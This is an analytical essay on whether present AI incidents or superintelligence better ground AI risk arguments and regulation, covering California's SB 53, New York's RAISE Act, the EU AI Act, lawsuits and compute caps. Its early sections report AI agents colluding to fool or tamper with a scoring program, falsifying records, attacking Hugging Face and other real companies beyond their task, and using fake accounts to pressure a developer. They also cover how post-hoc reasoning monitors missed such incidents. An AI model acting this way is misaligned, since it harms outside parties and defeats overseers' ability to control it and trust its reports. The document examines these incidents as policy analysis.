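A case based on present capabilities relies on past events, including several in 2026. In some, AI agents planned and carried out attacks on real companies, so that evidence depends on agency. In others, people may have acted on a machine's mistake or feared what criminals would do with a capable tool, and the machine needed no goal. None of these events required superintelligence or consciousness.

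### Agents that helped each other cheat

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case involving agency. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of individual agents’ actions and written reasoning.

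OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a message board that nobody had authorised, and other agents found it. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

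Within hours the agents had worked out how to get the right answer to any of the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of them tried to fool or tamper with the program. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the rest something useful. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on how the agents got their answers.

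Amodei described the targets as unrelated to the agents' task, but the investigators' account suggests a closer connection, since the agents were still trying to get a passing score. This fits instrumental convergence well. The agents sought access to other computers and help from other agents because both were useful for a modest goal. The attack also gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AIs would cooperate. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought the research would help everyone on the board, and because they tended to help their peers.

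The agents were less formidable than these numbers suggest. They duplicated work, got into conflicts and crashed some of their own runs, and by 13 July they still had no general way past the scoring program. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, but all the falsifications the investigators saw were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, and Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

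The investigation was limited because OpenAI chose the period it covered, the investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also did not examine whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Predicting what later systems will do requires answers to both questions.

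### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, over seven test runs, in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. These were also hacking exercises, and each model worked alone. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

| Model | What it did | How it reasoned |
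|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated companies' accounts | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
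| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company, downloaded user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real, but took it for part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic's explanation changed. In July it said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it later walked back that letter. The September assessment also blames the models. It describes *biased reasoning*, which is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies their actions, and *recklessness*,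 which is continuing to try to solve a task even when this could do harm.

Some of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from experiments. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that it was not in a simulation. It more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its behaviour didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an honest mistake had caused the attack, better evidence should have made it less likely. Opus 4.7 did go ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

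Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. The models therefore caused harm much as Russell's coffee robot does, by pursuing an ordinary goal with too little regard for the people in the way. The incidents give little support to the further claim that such agents seek lasting power.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a separate case in August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so misconfiguration cannot explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts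 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The agents at OpenAI seldom seemed to attempt this kind of deception of a person.

### Mistakes that people act on

A system can also contribute to a disaster without planning anything. CNN reported in September 2026 that a false intelligence report, prepared with the help of AI, had nearly led US forces to act against a Chinese ship. An AI system can cause an incident like this just by making an error that people believe. The stakes were higher than in any of the hacking tests, since a clash between two nuclear powers could escalate.

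But false alarms are older than modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. A single near miss cannot show that AI has increased the danger. That would take evidence that AI makes false reports more common or more convincing, or gets them to commanders faster.

A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, had helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.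 Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The suggested causes have different implications for AI. Outdated intelligence could have led planners to the same building without AI. Over-reliance on AI is a human failing, but AI makes it possible, and speed probably makes it worse. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at the same time, so each target may have had more than 86 seconds of attention, but the rate suggests how much checking a military would need to keep up. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so Minab is not yet an established case of harm caused by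 AI, but it is a good reason to ask whether human approval is much of a safeguard at that pace.

### The PHP alarm

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that criminals with AI would attack before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

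By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a short time, and attackers who get in undetected have no reason to announce it. Still, the feared disaster had not happened, so only the disruption can count as evidence in a case built on facts.

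SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, thinks discoveries like these make the world safer. Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that an AI able to find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who will fix it, and that defenders have more people and money. The PHP flaws partly support this, because researchers found them first. But defenders also have to persuade millions of website owners to install a fix, and attackers can still target the sites that haven't installed it. The argument is more convincing about the long run than about the days after a flaw becomes known.

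### What chimpanzees can teach AI researchers

The events that involve agency are the most dramatic, so people are most likely to read too much into them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", she might have been inventing a name for it or signing separately about the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of his signs copied or responded to his trainers'. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They think research on scheming risks repeating these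 mistakes.

It is easy to read feelings into the July records. One agent reacted to finding the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and others risked their own scores for what they called the "collective". Language models learn from human writing, so these words are poor evidence of excitement or loyalty. But the main findings don't depend on the wording. Hundreds of programs shared information, divided up work and broke into a company's systems.

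These cases are also much better evidence of what a system can do under pressure than of how often it would do it elsewhere. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the message board, though many may never have come across it. Anthropic's tests were also unusual, because the company told models to hack and removed the protections that come with released products. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

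Summerfield's warning is usually a reason to doubt alarming interpretations, but it can apply to reassuring ones too. Anthropic now says its July explanation relied too heavily on Claude's own account. It changed its view after experiments that compared what the model did under different conditions. Such comparisons are better evidence than a remark in one record, whether sinister or innocent.

### Why a low risk today is not the whole answer

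In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but made no redactions.

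This verdict also applies to a case that rests only on existing systems. If those systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, their behaviour can show that AI does serious harm, which is the mildest of the three conclusions about AI danger. Hundreds of agents attacked a company, but this is consistent with low catastrophic risk because they did little damage and people could stop them.

The verdict covers only misalignment in Anthropic's models. It doesn't cover a war that starts with a false report, or criminals who use AI against hospitals. Someone can still argue that present systems could already cause a catastrophe in one of these ways, but they need separate evidence. No mass attacks have been reported, and the evidence so far is largely a near miss at sea and a strike on a school, though the cause of the strike is disputed.

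The argument from today's incidents to a future catastrophe also assumes that capabilities will keep growing and that alignment and safeguards will not improve enough to compensate. This assumption is especially important because METR considers the risk low on the grounds that the models are weak, and progress would remove that main protection. Greater capability would do less to raise the risk if it were low because the models were reliably aligned.

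A calculation with one of Anthropic's results shows how the two halves of the premise interact. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. If a newer model could do four times as much damage each time it went wrong, the expected damage per run would be about 1.5 times as high as before, even though the model behaved much better. Running more copies would raise the total further.

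There is good evidence for the first half of the premise. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research. Readers cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, because risk can be low and still be rising quickly.

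In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), Dung argued that more capable systems would be harder to align and would do more harm when misaligned. He based this on features shared by language models and game-playing programs that were already misaligned in small ways. Their misalignment was often hard to detect, predict and remedy. It did not depend on one design or training method, and it seemed to be the default result of machine learning.

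Several of these features reappeared in 2026. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe, and its first search of old records missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic also found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Systems from two companies, each with its own training methods, attacked outsiders. Dung had also observed that misalignment tends to make a system less useful. This is mildly reassuring because it gives companies a commercial reason to fix misalignment, but only when customers or developers can see it.

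The evidence for his conclusion that capable systems will be harder to align is mixed. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally become less common across its released models, and that more alignment training reduced it further. Mythos 5 was an exception and did unusually badly, but the newest models did best.

It's unclear how far to trust that improvement. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they notice they are being tested. If they are noticing the tests, the drop from 80% to 30% may be a poor guide to how they would behave outside them.

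Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Such a change would make today's incidents a poor guide to future systems, as Yudkowsky's comparison with the dragon suggests. A case based on present capabilities is therefore most useful for predicting near-term developments, such as Amodei's botnet scenario, which assumes only 6 to 12 months of further progress. That forecast is much more modest than one of superintelligence, but a sceptic can accept every fact about 2026 and still consistently reject it.

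### Is supervision enough?

Gyges does reject it. He writes that people can unplug today's AI, which depends on them constantly for electricity, hardware and maintenance. The systems that broke into things had instructions to do so, but they picked the wrong targets. His solution is to make people monitor their AI, as they do with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. He says there was one big incident in July and none since, because companies are now paying attention. He would start to worry about rogue AI if a system could get its own electricity, spare parts and guarded warehouse.

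Gyges considers AI companies "reasonably dangerous" because they make surveillance cheap for governments, have enormous wealth and encourage an arms race with China. These reasons for concern do not depend on superintelligence or on machines having goals of their own.

Gyges is right about the off switch, as far as July is concerned. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the company cut off the rest the next day. But OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended at once. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Gyges can answer that this is why people should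 watch more closely, so his argument depends on how well they can.

AI companies have got better at supervising their systems since July. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings and suggest changes, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and that the safeguards on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Supervision looks like a good answer to failures that companies already know about.

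Supervision is less reliable for failures that nobody has seen before. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records, far more than people could read, so it used automatic filters and then had Claude examine the 9.2 million they flagged. One kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The falsified entries in OpenAI's records were easy to spot, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Like METR's verdict, supervision here relies on the limits of the systems, and it works best on those that are not yet good at getting round it.

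The lack of reported incidents since July is also weaker evidence than Gyges suggests. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Gyges was writing in late November, so if a similar incident had happened in September and taken as long to discover, nobody would have known about it yet.

His remark about instructions fits some incidents better than others. Opus 4.7 was told to attack a company and chose a real one with the same name, which is close to the "reasonable mistake" he describes, and better instructions might have prevented it. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to contact each other or falsify records, and they already understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

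Airlines and banks also have inspectors whom they can't send away, whereas outsiders mostly assess AI companies by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Wijk and colleagues write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

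Gyges himself had made much the same complaint two months earlier. When Amodei offered to give evaluators such as METR lasting access to Anthropic, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to the company and too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. If he is right, AI does not yet have the kind of supervision that he says makes airlines and banks safe.

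## Which basis serves law and policy better?

Inspectors can ground an airliner or close a bank because a law gives them that power and sets out when they may use it. Lawmakers who want similar supervision for AI have to decide what will trigger it. They could base their rules on what existing systems can do or have done. They could also try to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built. Four questions apply to either basis:

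- Can lawmakers define the trigger clearly enough for a company to know whether a rule applies?
- Can a regulator or a court find the evidence?
- Does the rule take effect before the harm?
- Will it still work when the next model arrives?

### How existing laws define the danger

California's SB 53, the first US law of its kind, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident". The model must also do at least one of the following:

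- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

None of this requires superintelligence or consciousness. The clause on weapons covers misuse, so it applies even if the model has no agency. Crimes that a model commits without supervision would normally involve an agent, but a court wouldn't have to decide whether the agent really wanted anything, because the law covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives".

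The thresholds are far lower than those in the debate about catastrophe. Carlsmith's threshold for damage, for example, is a thousand times as high. Low thresholds make the law easier to apply, since courts already know how to count deaths and value property. But they mean that a legislator could vote for a law on "catastrophic risk" without believing that AI might end humanity.

The definition leaves out some harms that people worry about. Gradual disempowerment and most of the accumulating harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario involve no single incident. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it wouldn't cover a lawful military strike that hit the wrong building because of an AI error.

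New York uses nearly identical definitions in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference is how quickly developers must report a critical safety incident. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives them 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

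The European Union compares models with one another. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to society as a whole and doesn't require a single incident, so it could in principle cover harms that build up slowly.

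### Will the definitions last?

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A new model with that ability could then be well below California's threshold, though still just above Europe's.

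The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and *Recital 111* says it should change as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes.

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones avoids this problem but creates another, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model appears. According to the copy of Article 51 of the EU AI Act published by Mishcon de Reya, the European Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk after a warning from its scientific panel, but only if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to the high-impact standard. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic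 risk, and that it might then need to pass another law.

The clauses about harm should last longer, because fifty deaths count the same whatever kind of system causes them, and a company can't avoid the definition by training its next model differently. These clauses are much less useful for deciding in advance which companies to supervise, so all three laws also use computing power.

### Reporting after the harm

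SB 53 imposes some duties before anything goes wrong. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. But the companies write these plans themselves, and most of the incidents they must report have already hurt somebody.

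In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was not catastrophic. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations may not cover the one OpenAI was running, although KQED also said that it does. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. But the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that "demonstrates materially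 increased catastrophic risk", which is much harder to prove than a death.

Lawmakers created part of this gap when they amended the bill. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late changes limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers also strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk, which an earlier version had set at 100 people.

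In 2024 California considered a more forward-looking bill, SB 1047. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes an official description of the bill as dealing with "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so the veto is poor evidence that lawmakers will reject any rule about future AI.

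### California's case against OpenAI

A state can also use laws that have nothing to do with AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

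California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and does not claim that the agents had turned against humanity. The suit is therefore about a company's carelessness, which courts deal with every day.

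Each known incident also makes it harder to call the next one unforeseeable. In June 2026 OpenAI might have argued that nobody could have expected hundreds of its agents to attack another company, but it could hardly say that about a second attack. Bonta says the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI holds most of the evidence. According to Bonta, it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has yet decided who is right.

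Other states have also sought information. A coalition of 15 demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August. These officials had a specific, real incident to ask about.

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued under the same unfair-competition law and asked for much more. They want to halt further development by five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their complaint starts with past incidents, but those did limited damage and might justify only better safeguards. To justify a halt, the nonprofits add predictions from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair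 Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", and warns of AI that improves itself until it is superhumanly powerful.

These statements are good evidence that the companies knew people feared a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that one is likely, because executives' forecasts can be wrong. Bonta also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its tests properly without believing that warning, while the nonprofits' case for a halt depends heavily on such predictions.

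### Acting without a published trigger

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it can act much faster than a court. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to new models, and had stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Conner's October article in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

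The government acted on existing models without waiting for a catastrophe, and it could do the same to the next model without rewriting a law. But companies could not tell from a published rule what would trigger another withdrawal, and outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether this one was justified. Export controls are also a strange way to deal with a dangerous model, because they depend on who uses it or where, and an agent can break into computers from inside the United States.

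### Can a law ban what does not exist?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence don't want to wait for an incident. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

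Governments have several times banned things that didn't exist, contrary to the common reply that nobody can. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had put one, and many countries have outlawed human cloning although nobody is known to have cloned a person. The people who drafted these bans could describe what they were forbidding because they knew what a nuclear weapon was and how cloning worked.

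Nobody knows exactly how to build a superintelligence, so a ban can't just name the method. Basing the ban on a system's abilities is also hard. The statement describes a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but a developer can test for that only after training the system, when the ban has already failed. A company could also argue that a model that surpassed everyone at science and strategy was legal because it was bad at poetry. The conditions for lifting the ban would need definitions too, since someone would have to decide when scientists broadly agreed.

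A workable ban would need to restrict something earlier, such as the computing power used to develop an AI system. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed this in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Countries would agree on a maximum amount and ban anything above it. They would also set up an agency to enforce the treaty, prepare for emergencies and protect whistleblowers.

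The cap on computing power is a much better legal trigger than the word "superintelligence". A company knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use, and inspectors could look for large data centres and concentrations of chips. But the cap is a poor measure of danger, because it would block large but harmless models and miss small but dangerous ones. As developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, countries would also have to keep agreeing to lower the cap. The treaty would take effect before any harm occurred, but only if every country able to train a superintelligent system joined or faced enough pressure to comply.

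International law might give governments a reason to negotiate. Druzin and his co-authors argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and the *precautionary principle*, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be serious and irreversible. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, governments would still have to decide whether to cap computing power, license developers or do something else. A risk merely above zero also can't be enough to trigger the duty, since almost every powerful technology carries one.

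### When every AI is a "Super Intelligence"

A rule that relied on the word "superintelligence" would now also be ambiguous. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. On the same day, companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

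Under this official usage, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would cover spam filters and translation programs. Opponents could use that reading to make the 2025 statement look absurd. A politician could also promise strict safeguards for "Super Intelligence" and mean only that banks should check their chatbots. The term has also spread to company names, including those of two defendants in the nonprofits' suit, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp.

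Lawmakers can avoid the confusion by specifying in the law the property they care about. The new vocabulary is unlikely to affect SB 53, because the law defines a frontier model by its generality and computing power. The same would be true of a treaty that capped computing power. But campaigners who want a law specifically against superintelligence now have to explain that they do not mean what the White House means by the word.

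The table compares the two bases on the original four questions.

| | Present capabilities | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger? | Yes for deaths, damage and computing power, but loss of control is harder to define | Only if the rule restricts something else, such as computing power |
| Evidence? | Incidents and tests, though companies hold most of the records | Forecasts and trends for the danger, chips and data centres for enforcement |
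| Before the harm? | Sometimes, but many duties start only after an incident | Yes, if enough countries take part |
| Still works for the next model? | Clauses about harm do, but computing thresholds need updates | The aim stays the same, but countries must keep lowering the cap |

Present capabilities are clearly a better basis for laws that courts can apply today. Their weakness is that laws based on them may come too late, which matters most to people who expect superintelligence.

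### Why the choice might matter

The two bases imply different views of how much time people have. This is the strongest argument against the view that lawmakers should pass the laws they can, whatever reason persuades them.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous now but doesn't become overwhelmingly powerful for another 20 years. The outcome will then depend on the laws, safety methods and institutions that people develop in the meantime. Since they have time to learn, they can reasonably let AI improve as fast as the technology allows and correct problems as they appear. But if superintelligence arrives within a few years, or differs so much from earlier systems that experience with them is little help, letting development continue could be a fatal mistake.

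An advocate who leaves superintelligence out of the argument may persuade listeners that AI is dangerous without persuading them that development should halt. A listener might accept that AI can break into computers and support a law on reporting break-ins, yet still be comfortable with companies building ever more capable systems. Gradual disempowerment fits this view because it is slow and seems to leave plenty of time to respond. Arguing for a halt requires the more disputed claim that change may come suddenly or be unlike anything people have practised dealing with.

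Recent laws show why the amount of time matters. A legislator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, then revised it with the governor, and it will take effect about a year and a half after the first vote. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could overtake human experts in less time than that. A legislature that waited for an incident might finish its law after the systems it was written for were obsolete.

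The argument is weaker as a claim about what people must logically support. Someone who expects slow progress can still want strict limits, especially if they think people will lose bargaining power before they notice. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may oppose a ban because they think it would fail or would leave the least careful country in the lead. The forecast affects which policies look reasonable, but so do beliefs about whether governments can carry them out.

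### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the best case for relying on a slower picture of AI, in which people and organisations set the pace of its effects. In their November 2026 essay, they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

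Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital is more resilient if it can treat patients while its computers are down, and a country is more resilient if it can develop a vaccine quickly. These measures do well on the fourth question because they don't depend on which model or person causes the harm. They also need no legal trigger, so a government can pay for backup systems without first deciding whether an AI has evaded anyone's control.

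Bonta argues that governments, businesses and other internet users shouldn't have to protect themselves at their own expense from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Resilience could let a careless company pass its costs on to everyone else. But governments could tax AI companies to pay for resilience, or make them liable for the damage they cause, so this objection is a reason to combine resilience with rules for developers.

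People who expect superintelligence have a more basic objection. Backup systems limit the damage from a botnet until people eventually remove it, but they would be much less use against a superintelligence that could find every backup and stop people from using it. Resilience is therefore well worth building if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change. If they are wrong, it may still prevent the smaller catastrophes and give people more time, but it can't replace a way of controlling the most powerful systems.

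### Acting early or acting on good evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by Bengio, says policymakers face an *evidence dilemma*. Rules made early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first.

Some people respond by asking for "evidence-based" AI policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable but warn against setting the standard of proof too high. Some risks are harder to document than others, so a strict standard makes governments systematically neglect the harder ones. Defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

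They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals that would help governments identify and study AI risks. This improves on the usual debate because the amount of evidence depends partly on the law. After the Hugging Face break-in, KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to mention it. A legislator who cites the lack of known incidents as a reason not to require reporting is arguing in a circle, because incidents can stay unknown when companies don't have to report them.

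SB 53 produces less evidence than it could. The state keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Late amendments also limited whistleblower protection to employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. A contractor, or an engineer who noticed a problem outside her job, might have no protection. Requiring companies to report near misses would be especially useful, because these provide evidence while the harm is still small.

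Such rules can't fully resolve the dilemma, because even good reporting won't expose an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Casper and his co-authors' approach works best against dangers that emerge gradually. For sudden ones, governments have to decide how much to spend or forbid based on an argument.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky suggests a compromise in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government decides in advance which protections a model must have if it gains a particular dangerous ability. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that users can't easily get it to do so.

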